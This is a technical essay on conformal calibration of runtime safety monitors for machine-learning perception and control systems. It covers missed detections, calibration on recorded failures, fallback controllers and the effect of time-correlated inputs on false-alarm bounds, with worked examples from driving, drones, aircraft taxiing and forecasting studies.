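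Hallberg Szabadváry shows that mixing in a second score, the distance of the pair $(x, y)$ from its usual mean, makes this particular change detectable, though the mixture may miss other changes. The two scores can also run as separate detectors, but each then needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-alarm rate down, for example a rate of 2.5% each for a total of 5%. In theory, the best score for detection is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under $Q$ and under $P$, but using it requires knowing $Q$. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open how common perfect blind spots are, and suggests that they may be rare or even impossible for most scores used in practice. However, an attacker who knows the score could look for one.

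### The frozen camera

A camera stuck on one image creates a blind spot without any attacker or special geometry. Kaur and colleagues simulated this fault with 27 clear-weather drives in CARLA. They picked a random moment in each drive and replaced every later image with the image from that moment. The autoencoder and β-VAE detectors, which score frames one at a time, performed poorly.

If a detector gives each image a fixed score and raises an alarm on single frames, its probability of detecting a frozen image is just the false-alarm rate, because the frozen image is a randomly chosen normal frame. At ε = 0.05, the detector misses about 19 freezes in 20, and in the remaining case it raises an alarm on every frame until someone intervenes. An ordinary hardware fault can therefore produce the failure described in Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

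Pooling frames helps only a little. When the image freezes, the mixture martingale would count the same p-value repeatedly, so its wealth would eventually grow only if that p-value were below $1/e$, or about 0.37. It would miss the other 63% of freezes, including those in which the stuck image shows an ordinary road.

CODiT does better because it scores a window of frames and can respond to the lack of movement. But a working camera also delivers nearly identical frames when the car is waiting at a red light, and no score computed from the video alone can reliably separate two clips that look the same. The car would need another measurement, such as wheel speed, which would show that the picture was frozen as soon as the car started moving.

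An engineer who had anticipated this fault could have caught it with a few lines of code that check whether successive images are identical. A general novelty detector is supposed to catch the faults that nobody anticipated, and no test results exist for those.

### Novel inputs that do no harm

Not every missed detection matters. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), a small neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. A run is safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. Lin and colleagues trained the network under one set of conditions, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations at each setting.

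Each run's familiarity was measured by its estimated likelihood among runs from the training conditions, and its safety by its smallest margin to either limit. For many settings, the likelihood dropped sharply while the safety margin stayed high. The controller coped well on average with changes in the pole's mass, but tended to do worse as gravity increased and for a certain range of pole lengths. A perfect novelty detector would have raised an alarm in the harmless cases as well as the dangerous ones.

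The experiment is small. The controller reads four numbers instead of a camera image, and 20 steps leaves little time for a fall. But image classifiers behave similarly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) report that a network classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and 80.4% after they brightened the images. With more brightening, accuracy fell to 55.2% and then 37.9%. They point out that it isn't obvious how much brightening makes an image novel.

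Suppose the first level of brightening counts as novel, and a perfect novelty detector sees 1,000 original and 1,000 brightened photographs. It rejects all the brightened ones, which discards 196 of the network's wrong answers but also 804 correct ones. It accepts all the originals, including 63 that the network gets wrong.

Those 63 errors show that normal inputs can also lead to harm. Pedestrians in dark clothing may be well represented in the training data, and the network may still fail to detect one. A novelty detector correctly raises no alarm in this case, but the car may hit the pedestrian. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches, whether or not the inputs are novel.

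Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, assign different checks to several monitors for a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One checks that the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, another looks for unfamiliar images, and another checks the network's internal activity or output for signs of a mistake. Dario and colleagues add that some faults can't be traced to any feature of the input, so even a perfect check on the images would miss some failures.

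### Where the harm comes from

These cases can be put into one equation. Take a whole trajectory, such as a drive, as the unit. Let $H$ be the event that the drive ends in harm, and call a drive novel if it includes novel inputs and normal if it doesn't. Then

$$P(H) = \underbrace{P(H,\ \text{novel},\ \text{no alarm})}_{\text{missed}} + \underbrace{P(H,\ \text{novel},\ \text{alarm})}_{\text{detected too late}} + \underbrace{P(H,\ \text{normal})}_{\text{normal inputs}}.$$

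The middle term also includes drives in which the alarm came in time but the fallback failed. "No alarm" means no alarm before the harm occurred.

The false-alarm guarantee, even if it holds per drive, only limits $P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{normal})$ to at most ε. That probability isn't in the "missed" or "detected too late" terms. The "normal inputs" term includes crashes in which the network made a mistake and no alarm sounded, and ε doesn't limit those either. It does limit the small part of that term that comes from harm following a false alarm, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking, because such harm can't occur more often than false alarms do.

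Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 drives are novel, and that half of the novel drives with a missing or late alarm end in a collision. Two detectors each have a false-alarm limit of 1% per drive.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Novel drives with no alarm | 4 | 60 |
| Novel drives with a late alarm | 6 | 20 |
| Collisions in novel drives | 5 | 40 |
| Collisions in normal drives | 3 | 3 |
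| Limit on expected false alarms | 99 | 99 |

Under the same guarantee, detector B results in 43 collisions instead of eight. Tightening ε to 0.1% would lower the limit on false alarms from 99 to about 10, but with the same scores it would prevent none of the collisions in novel drives and would probably cause more, because a higher threshold makes alarms rarer and later.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that separate these effects: the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the performance lost, which the paper calls the availability cost. A conformal guarantee limits only the part of the availability cost that comes from needless interruptions on normal inputs. Needless interruptions on harmless novel inputs, such as the 804 correctly classified photographs, also add to the availability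 cost, but they don't count as false alarms, so ε doesn't limit them.

### Why control false alarms at all?

Defenders of conformal calibration can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that detection rates mean very little without a common false-alarm rate. A detector that catches 95% of foggy drives may be better than one that catches 80%, or it may just raise more alarms in all weather. Statisticians have long dealt with this by fixing the false-alarm rate first and then looking for the test that detects the most. Calibration sets the false-alarm rate, so the designer can focus on finding a score that detects more.

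The comparison is fair only if the detectors' actual false-alarm rates are similar, and using the same ε doesn't ensure that. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, the autoencoder's false-alarm rate was far below ε, which put it at a disadvantage. The ranking also holds only for the novelties tested, as the β-VAE's opposite results on snow and fog showed.

The other part of the reply is about how people respond to false alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that unnecessary interventions make a perception system less available. A driver tired of false alarms may switch the detector off, and then it misses everything. This is a plausible argument for keeping the false-alarm rate low, but the simulated drives can't show what rate people will tolerate, because no one was in the car. The argument also gives no reason to expect few misses while the detector is on.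 To judge that, a buyer would need the measured miss rate for each kind of novelty tested, at the stated false-alarm rate, and the number of runs used to measure it.

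## Can missed detections be bounded by calibrating on examples of failure?

Missed detections can be bounded if future failures resemble the ones already collected. Engineers can calibrate on recorded unsafe episodes instead of normal data. These might be near-collisions, dropped objects, or runs in which the camera network made a dangerous error. The rank argument then limits the probability of missing the next unsafe episode, but the false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed.

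### Ranking failures instead of normal inputs

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the scores of $n$ unsafe episodes, with higher scores still meaning stranger or more dangerous. Let $\eta$ be the miss rate the engineer will accept, and let $m$ be $\eta(n+1)$ rounded down. The monitor raises an alarm when a score is at least as high as the $m$-th lowest of the unsafe scores. If a new unsafe episode is exchangeable with the collected ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions, and the monitor misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest $m$:

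$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \frac{m}{n+1} \le \eta.$$

With 25 unsafe episodes and $\eta = 5\%$, $m$ is 1. The threshold is the lowest of the 25 scores, and the miss probability is at most 1/26, or 3.8%. If the engineer sets $\eta$ below 1/26, $m$ is zero and the monitor must always raise an alarm. By contrast, a detector calibrated on too few normal examples never raises one.

The bound again holds on average over calibration sets, so a particular monitor's miss rate may exceed it. The table assumes independent episodes and a threshold set at the lowest unsafe score.

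| Unsafe episodes | Smallest bound on the miss rate | Chance that one monitor's true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 63% |
| 25 | 3.8% | 28% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.6% |

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed this approach for robots. Their rule calibrates by category, as in the separation of day from night, with "unsafe" as the category. It rounds the other way, so its bound is $\eta + 1/(n+1)$, and an engineer who wants 5% from 30 examples has to set $\eta$ to about 1.8%. They recommend about one and a half times the minimum number of examples, or roughly 30 for a 5% limit.

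They contrast this with a standard statistical guarantee, which they say needs on the order of $1/\eta^2$ examples. Their formula for that guarantee gives 461 unsafe examples for 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. This figure exaggerates the saving because the formula uses a loose inequality. The chance that 45 independent failures all score above the 5th percentile of failure scores is $0.95^{45}$, just under 10%, so 45 examples give the same confidence.

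### What happens to the false alarms

Like the false-alarm bound, the miss bound holds even for a random score. Such a score meets a 5% limit on misses by raising an alarm on about 95% of all inputs, safe or not. When Luo and colleagues used random noise as the score for a robot that picks up objects, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the monitor raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of the grasps that would have succeeded.

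The false-alarm rate of a real score depends on how far apart the safe and unsafe scores lie. In the earlier Gaussian example, with $d$ now the mean of the unsafe scores, the threshold for a 5% miss rate is $d - 1.645$ if there are plenty of unsafe examples. The false-alarm rate is then 0.9% if $d = 4$ and 74% if $d = 1$, which matches the earlier miss rates with the two kinds of error swapped.

When unsafe examples are scarce, a single one can cause many false alarms. Suppose 24 of 25 failures score above 6 and the last scores 0.5 because nothing in the image looked odd. The threshold for a 5% limit on missed detections is then 0.5, and the monitor will flag a large share of normal inputs. Discarding that example would reduce false alarms but would also invalidate the bound.

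Targeting a lower miss rate than the data support greatly increases false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that, with $n$ failures and a target miss rate of $\eta$, any rule based only on the ranking of scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(n+1)\eta$. With 25 failures and a target of 1%, that minimum is 74%, however good the score is.

With both safe and unsafe calibration data, an engineer can compute the lowest threshold that meets the false-alarm limit and the highest that meets the miss limit. If the first is no higher than the second, any threshold between them meets both limits. Otherwise, no threshold does, and the team has to find a better score or accept more errors of one kind. In the Gaussian example, keeping both rates at or below 5% requires $d$ to be at least 3.3.

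Sometimes such a score can't be computed from the available data. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only camera images rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once. The camera can't show whether the bottle is full, so a monitor that relies on it must also stop many harmless movements with an empty bottle to catch nearly all spills. Kim and colleagues report that conformal calibration made the robot safer but more conservative.

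### Driver warnings and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues tested their driver warning system on recordings of real traffic. An existing network, Trajectron++, predicted where nearby road users would go, and the warning system scored each situation by the predicted distance to them. Road users in the car's direction of travel counted as closer than those at the same distance to the side. A situation was unsafe if the true distance, measured the same way, later fell below a set limit. Because the system detected danger rather than novelty, familiar situations could also trigger it.

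The nuScenes dataset has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore. The dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. Trajectories within a scene are correlated, so Luo and colleagues drew one at random from each scene. This left 50 to 70 unsafe calibration examples in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate per trajectory was well below 1%.

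That is a good result for so few examples, but a driver might still find the false alarms annoying. If each trajectory represents 20 seconds of driving, a 1% rate would mean nearly two false alarms an hour.

The miss rates also vary widely around their averages. For the Lyft data with $\eta = 6\%$, Luo and colleagues report a variance of 0.0014 across splits, which they describe as very low. This is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half of the target. Using fifty independent calibration examples would by itself cause a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so the reported spread is not evidence of unusual correlation between misses. But a company that calibrates once could easily end up with a miss rate near 10%.

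In the grasping test, a network estimated the probability that a robot gripper would pick up and move a synthetic object, and the monitor warned of likely failures.

| Setting η | Misses among failed grasps | False alarms among successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

Halving the permitted miss rate nearly tripled the false alarms. The lower limit may still be better in a warehouse, where a false alarm wastes a few seconds and a miss may lead to a broken product.

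The bound applies to each unsafe situation separately, even if the situations are correlated. Luo and colleagues consider this adequate for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision. They concede that it is less useful to a company with a large fleet, because one storm could cause many misses on the same day without violating the bound.

### A monitor with a fallback plan

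A timely warning helps only if the system can respond safely. A delivery drone that loses its vision over a busy road, for example, shouldn't simply land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) designs the monitor and the controller together so that a safe response is available whenever the alarm sounds.

The method starts with a perception error bound, the largest error in the network's estimates that the controller has to tolerate. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the bound was 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in distance from the centreline. Any larger error counts as a perception fault. A larger bound makes the controller drive more cautiously all the time, while a smaller one makes it abandon the task sooner.

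The method also uses a safe recovery set, a set of states in which the system can stay safe without using the network. For the drone, these are all the states in which it has landed away from the road, and for the aircraft, all those in which it has stopped on the runway. The recovery controller uses only measurements that don't depend on the network, such as speed, and Sinha and colleagues assume that these measurements stay accurate throughout.

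The main controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step it makes two plans:

1. a normal plan that pursues the task using the network's estimates;
2. a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without further help from the network, for every disturbance and every tolerable perception error.

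Both plans must begin with the same action, so the system can still follow the rest of the fallback plan if the alarm sounds at the next step. An alarm at the first faulty step is early enough because the system made that plan one step earlier, when the estimates were still within the bound.

Two simulated drone flights show why the controller has to plan ahead. In one, the drone's vision failed during a landing. A conventional controller crashed, but the new one broke off the landing and flew away. In the other, a drone had to cross a road. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure crash-landed on the road. The new controller slowed down on the near side, stayed able to land there, and crossed only once it had found a plan that could reach the far side. Both flights used a perfect fault detector, so they tested the controller and not the calibration.

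### From the first fault to a whole run

A run contains many checks, and their scores are strongly correlated. Sinha and colleagues avoid this correlation by using only the novelty score at the first faulty time step of each calibration run that has a fault. If the runs are independent, so are these scores.

The monitor misses the fault only if it raises no alarm at any step up to and including the first faulty one. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the probability of no alarm at the first faulty step, which calibration already bounds. This holds however the steps are correlated, because extra checks can only add chances to raise the alarm. Extra checks can also make a false alarm more likely, since one alarm at any step interrupts a normal run. Bounding the probability of a false alarm per run therefore requires calibration on whole successful runs.

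If $n$ calibration runs had faults, the resulting end-to-end claim is

$$P(\text{safe for the whole run}) \ge 1 - \eta - \frac{1}{n+1} - d_{\text{TV}}.$$

The last term is the total variation distance between the distributions of first faults in calibration and in service. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The claim also requires an accurate model of the vehicle's motion, bounded disturbances and a feasible fallback plan at the start.

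Sinha and colleagues state that the last term is zero if the environment stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller with a perfect fault detector. This isn't quite right, because in service the real monitor stops some runs before their first fault, and the runs that reach a fault without an alarm tend to have low scores. Suppose 100 runs would have had a fault without the monitor. If the monitor stops 80 of them before the fault and misses 5 of the remaining 20, it has missed 5% of the faults that would have occurred but 25% of those that did.

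The end-to-end claim still holds despite this objection. Until the first alarm, a run in service follows the same path as it would have under the perfect detector. The missed runs are therefore among the runs that would have had a fault under that detector and a score too low for an alarm, and calibration limits the size of that group. The probability that a run ends in a missed fault is the figure to quote, rather than the miss rate among the faults that occur.

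### Taxiing in bad weather

The test used X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and position. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the runway centreline. In a demonstration without a monitor, rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

For the main test, Sinha and colleagues calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 more. On average, a third of the runs included darkness, blur, image noise, rain or snow at a random severity, starting 13 to 19 seconds into the run. The novelty score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The measured miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting. The rate of needless fallbacks in runs without a fault was close to zero even when the bound on misses was as low as 5%.

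With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over would otherwise have ended in failure. In the rest, stopping was unnecessary in practice, even when the network's error had exceeded the tolerance. These unnecessary stops are also disruptive, because the framework doesn't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

Calibration took little work compared with retraining the network, but comparing 100 runs with 40,000 images somewhat overstates the difference, because finding the first fault in a run requires knowing the true position throughout. Sinha and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 runs had a fault. If faults occurred only in bad weather, there were probably about 30, which would put the smallest possible bound near 3%.

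The calibration and test runs came from the same simulator with the same mix of weather. The experiment therefore confirms that the method works when its assumption holds, but provides little evidence of how well it would work on a real runway.

### Learning from runs that a person stopped

People can sometimes recognise unsafe behaviour even when nobody can define it. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, asked a person to watch a robot's runs and stop any that became unsafe. They used the last state of each stopped run, such as a drone's position, angle and speed, as a calibration example.

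Their simplest monitor raises an alarm when the current state is within a threshold distance of any earlier failure. To set the threshold, it measures the distance from each of the $n$ failures to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts these distances from shortest to longest, and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\eta)$, rounded up. This is a form of full conformal prediction without the usual recalculation for each new input. Leaving the new state out can only lengthen the distances between failures and their nearest neighbours, which makes the monitor more cautious, so a single threshold computed in advance keeps the guarantee.

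Distance from earlier failures is a crude score. A drone may pass close to the site of a crash on a route that many other flights took safely. The improved score is therefore

$$\text{distance to nearest safe state} - \text{distance to nearest unsafe state},$$

written here so that higher means more dangerous. The safe runs affect only the score, and the threshold still comes from the failures, so the miss bound doesn't change.

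Feldman and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone whose controller had no information about four obstacles. The drone hit one in 52% of flights. They used 25 unsafe flights and a varying number of safe ones, and repeated the experiment 20 times with 500 test flights each. All versions of the score met the miss bound, but the one that combined safe and unsafe states raised fewer false alarms than a score based on either kind alone. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, performed about as well, but it needed separate calibration data. Setting aside 10 of the 25 failures for calibration left 15 for training and raised the smallest possible miss bound from 3.8% to 9.1%.

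The method also worked with camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The monitor used 30 of these and 100 safe flights, and its average rate of missed detections stayed below the limit for every image representation tested. Another person might have stopped different flights. If two people disagree, Feldman and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate region for each and raising an alarm in either region.

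As in the taxiing study, the bound applies to a whole run, because a monitor that raises no alarm during the run also raises none at the moment the person would have stopped the run. But an alarm at that moment counts as a success even if it is too late to avoid a crash. The person has to stop runs early enough to leave time for a response, or the engineers have to label an earlier state as the unsafe one.

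### Where do the failures come from?

Collecting 25 failures takes about 50 flights with a drone that crashes in half of them, but about 25,000 drives with a car that gets into danger once in 1,000. Teams therefore look for failures in simulators, old records, or supervised trials under deliberately difficult conditions. Luo and colleagues point out that unsafe examples can be far more common in the calibration data than in service, because only the unsafe examples set the threshold.

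The mix of failures used for calibration matters. Feldman and colleagues calibrated their drone monitor with a 5% limit on misses, using 25 collisions from flights that all started on one side of the room. As more of the test flights started on the other side, where the drone hit different obstacles, the miss rate rose well above 5%. When a quarter of the calibration flights started on the other side, the miss rate stayed close to 5% whatever the mix in the test. The calibration set needed examples of both kinds of failure, but not in the same proportions as the test.

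The same thing can happen with a simulator. Suppose it produces realistic rain, snow and darkness but no glare from a low sun, and such glare causes 20% of perception faults on real runways. If glare lowers the novelty score by washing out the image, the monitor may miss all of those faults. The total miss rate could then be as high as $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 24\%$, even though every simulated test supported the 5% limit.

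The bound depends only on the detector's scores, so it can hold even if the simulator doesn't look real. Simulated and real rain could be easy to tell apart and still produce similar scores at the moment of a fault. If real faults score higher than simulated ones, misses become even rarer. But simulated faults may be too obvious. A designer trying to produce failures will tend to turn up the rain until the network fails, and a threshold based on those runs may be too high to catch a fault caused by drizzle on a real camera.

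A team can detect such a gap only by testing the monitor on real failures. If it has ten real failures and the monitor catches them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on the real miss rate is still 26%. A team with many more could calibrate on them directly, without the simulator.

Acting on the monitor's output can also change which failures occur. When Feldman and colleagues made their controller steer around the suspected unsafe region at all times, 32% of 50 flights still ended in a crash, often at the corners of obstacles, which the original controller had rarely hit. Keeping the original controller until the first alarm and then steering towards an earlier safe flight reduced crashes to 14%, because the calibration remained valid up to the alarm. Unlike the aircraft's fallback plan, this manoeuvre has no proof that it will succeed.

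The miss rate can be as high as 100% for a kind of failure that nobody has seen or simulated, because there are no examples of it to calibrate on. Running an ordinary novelty detector alongside the failure-calibrated monitor may catch some of these failures. The extra alarms can't cause more failures of the known kinds to be missed, so the miss bound still holds, but operators then get the false alarms from both monitors.

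## What goes wrong when successive inputs are correlated in time?

The false-alarm bound assumes that a new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Video frames violate this assumption because each one depends on the last. At 20 frames a second, a car travelling at 90 km/h moves only 1.25 metres between frames, so consecutive images are nearly identical, and if one looks strange the next probably will too. The average false-alarm rate per frame often barely changes as a result, but a martingale's bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm may no longer hold.

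### Dependence, drift and feedback

Dependence between neighbouring inputs breaks exchangeability even if long-run conditions never change. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts daily temperature. If every calibration day comes from a long mild spell and the model is deployed just after a heat spike, while the weather is still hot, its first errors will be larger than almost any in the calibration set, even though the climate hasn't changed.

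With drift, the distribution changes suddenly, gradually or with the seasons. A car's camera lens collects scratches, for example, and the trees along the road lose their leaves. Suppose scores on normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the engineers set the threshold at ε = 0.05, and the mean then rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each month. The alarm rate per frame reaches 13% after five months and 26% after ten. A larger calibration set wouldn't prevent this, because it would only measure the original distribution more precisely. A driver whose car still works well in autumn will count these alarms as false, although strictly speaking they aren't, because the drifted inputs no longer come from the reference distribution.

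Feedback arises when the system's response to an alarm changes its later inputs. Suppose a false alarm makes a car slow down on an open road. If few calibration drives include slow driving on open roads, the next images will also look novel to the detector, and the first false alarm will cause more. Calibration data recorded with the alarm switched off can't show this effect.

### One second of identical scores

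To isolate the effect of dependence, consider an extreme example in which a detector's score jumps to a new, independent value every 20 frames (one second) and stays constant in between. A calibration set of 1,000 consecutive frames that starts at a jump then contains only 50 distinct values, each repeated 20 times.

At ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 50th-highest of the 1,000 scores. The two highest distinct values fill the first 40 places, so the 50th score is the third-highest distinct value. A normal frame from a later second raises an alarm if its score ranks among the top three of 51 independent values, which has probability 3/51, or 5.9%. The excess over 5% is small here but becomes serious at stricter alarm levels.

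| Alarm level ε | Average rate per frame, independent frames | Average rate per frame, one-second blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

In the last two rows, the one-second blocks put the threshold at the highest calibration score. Calibration with only fifty distinct values can't produce a stricter threshold that still allows alarms.

The true rate also varies much more from one calibration set to another. For ε = 0.05, its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points with independent frames and 3.3 points with one-second blocks. About one detector in nine would have a false-alarm rate above 10% per frame, compared with fewer than one in a million if the frames were independent.

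False alarms now come in runs of 20 frames, so the roughly 4,200 false-alarm frames in an hour of normal driving fall within only about 210 separate seconds. This clustering makes a whole drive more likely to be free of false alarms. At an actual false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per frame, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour is 99.9% if the frames are independent, but only 30% with one-second blocks.

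The engineer can restore the per-frame bound by keeping one calibration frame from each second. With 50 examples, the threshold for ε = 0.05 is the second-highest value, and the average false-alarm rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. At ε = 0.01, 50 examples are too few for the detector to raise any alarm, although the full set of 1,000 frames had looked large enough.

### Betting 20 times on the same evidence

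A conformal test martingale suffers far more, because it multiplies its bets together. With a betting exponent of 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by $0.5/\sqrt{0.05} = \sqrt{5}$. If the p-value stays at 0.05 for a whole second, the wealth grows by a factor of

$$\left(\sqrt{5}\right)^{20} = 5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

One normal second in 20 has a p-value this small or smaller, yet it counts in the martingale as evidence of nearly ten million to one.

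Suppose the calibration set is so large that each p-value is exactly uniform, and the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. Ville's inequality would limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. In the one-second example, the wealth reaches 20 within the first second if

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}\right)^{20} \ge 20,$$

which happens whenever $p$ is at most 0.185. About 19% of normal drives therefore raise a false alarm in their first second. Over an unlimited drive the probability rises to 43%, whereas it would be 2.5% with independent frames. Spreading the bets over all exponents, as the mixture martingale does, only lowers the first-second figure to about 17%.

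Let $W$ be the wealth of a gambler who bets once a second. These bets are fair, so Ville's inequality applies to $W$. A gambler who bets on all 20 frames has $W^{20}$ at the end of each second, which reaches 20 when $W$ reaches 1.16. Keeping the 5% limit would require an alarm threshold of $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$. In real video the scores change gradually and at varying speeds, so no such simple correction is available.

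### Does a short window help?

Cai and Koutsoukos recognised the problem, writing that on time-correlated inputs the martingale "will increase continuously even for in-distribution examples". This is slightly too strong. In the one-second example, the wealth typically shrinks by a factor of nearly 50 each second, although it swings enormously. It rises steadily only if the p-values stay small for much longer, as when a normal drive includes a long stretch of unusual road.

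This is why their SVDD detector pools only a short window of frames. They assume that frames arrive much faster than the scene changes, so the frames in a window differ mainly by random noise and are approximately exchangeable.

Even if the frames in a window are exchangeable with one another, their p-values may not be independent. Twenty identical frames are exchangeable, since shuffling them changes nothing, but they give the martingale 20 copies of one p-value. For the p-values to be independent, the frames in the window would also have to be exchangeable with the calibration frames.

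The window limits the effect of correlation, because the wealth can't build up over more than $N$ frames. In the braking test, the version with $N = 20$ and $\tau = 16$ raised one false alarm in roughly 15,000 normal windows, a far higher rate than independent p-values would explain. If all 20 frames in a window shared a p-value, any value below about 0.051 would trigger an alarm, so about one normal window in 20 would raise one. Partial dependence would produce a rate between these two extremes, although a single alarm is weak evidence for it.

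### Forecasts that share their targets

A monitor can also create dependence through the way it computes its scores. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied monitors for networks that forecast the next 96 values of a time series. The score for each forecast adds up its 96 squared errors, scaled by the expected error. The next forecast starts one step later, so it shares 95 of its 96 target values with the one before. If the individual errors are independent, scores $k$ steps apart have a correlation of

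$$\frac{96-k}{96} \quad \text{for } k < 96,$$

and zero beyond that.

To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated a monitor that was given the correct forecast and noise size. In one version, each forecast had independent noise, while in the other, overlapping forecasts shared noise, as they would in reality. Each score on its own had the same distribution in both versions. The martingale added each new score to its reference set, which avoided the separate problem of betting against a fixed calibration set.

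Each version had 60 runs of 20,000 steps. Under Ville's inequality, the wealth would reach 20 in at most three of those runs on average. It reached 20 in two or three runs with fresh noise, depending on how the software broke ties, and in 58 or 59 with shared noise.

Using only every 96th forecast removed the overlap. Han and colleagues proved that the scores are then independent again and that Ville's inequality applies. The wealth reached 20 in 0.9% of the thinned sequences, compared with 73.5% of unthinned stretches with the same number of scores, so the improvement didn't come merely from placing fewer bets.

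The proof doesn't extend to a forecaster that keeps learning, or to real data whose errors are correlated. On five public data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic records, the martingale reached 20 in all 180 replays. Many replays reused the same stream, so they amount to far fewer than 180 independent tests, but all 90 replays tested with a threshold of a million crossed that too. The errors of networks that didn't learn at all also triggered alarms. Thinning reduced crossings to 3% or 4% of sequences, compared with 63% to 67% of unthinned stretches of the same length. In the weather data, 13% to 19% of thinned sequences still crossed.

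Lowering the betting exponent reduced the number of false alarms. The wealth reached 20 in all 90 of these replays with an exponent of 0.9, in 43 with 0.5, and in only five with 0.1, which is about what Ville's inequality allows. But with an exponent of 0.1, the wealth shrinks at every p-value above 0.077. On these streams, the logarithm of the wealth had fallen more than 10,000 below that of the threshold by 60% of the way through, so the monitor had little chance of responding soon after a real change.

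Video detectors that score windows of frames have a similar overlap. CODiT's 16-frame window shares 15 frames with the next one. Using only every 16th window would remove the shared frames, but neighbouring windows would still show the same street in the same light.

### When the response changes the scores

Han and colleagues' forecasting system also had a feedback loop. It learned from its forecast errors to correct its forecasts, and a monitor tracked the same errors. An alarm increased the system's uncertainty about what it had learned and made it adapt faster.

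In the weather data, a disturbance of only three time steps made the errors grow out of control in every repeat with two of the three forecasting networks. Removing one part of the alarm response, a sudden fourfold increase in the system's estimate of its own uncertainty, prevented this and most of the other damage. The test gave the system the correct values immediately, before a deployed forecaster could have known them. With a realistic delay, runaway errors fell from 60 of 450 runs to two.

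Feedback can also hide a real change. After Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift, a detector that monitored the errors of the original, unchanging network raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a shift. The same detector raised no alarms when it monitored the errors of the learning system, which had already adapted to the change. This is a reason to keep a novelty detector's scoring rule fixed even if the component the detector monitors continues to learn.

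### What survives when dependence fades quickly

Engineers often apply conformal thresholds to time series and find that the error rate is close to the target. Two theoretical results explain why. Both concern conformal prediction intervals, but they apply equally to false alarms because an interval misses the true value exactly when a new score exceeds the calibration threshold.

Both results cover data that are stationary and mixing. Stationary means that a stretch of data has the same distribution whenever it begins. Mixing means that the distant past has little influence. One measure is

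$$\beta(a) = d_{\text{TV}}\big(P_{\text{past, future}},\; P_{\text{past}} \times P_{\text{future}}\big),$$

where the future starts $a$ steps after the past ends. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ compares their joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent. A process is β-mixing if $\beta(a)$ falls to zero as the gap grows. Many standard time-series models satisfy this condition.

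Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues proved in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) that the ordinary split method keeps its error rate, apart from a small penalty, when successive inputs are correlated in time. Their proof divides the data into blocks and compares widely separated blocks with independent ones. The blocks appear only in the proof, so the engineer doesn't have to choose their size.

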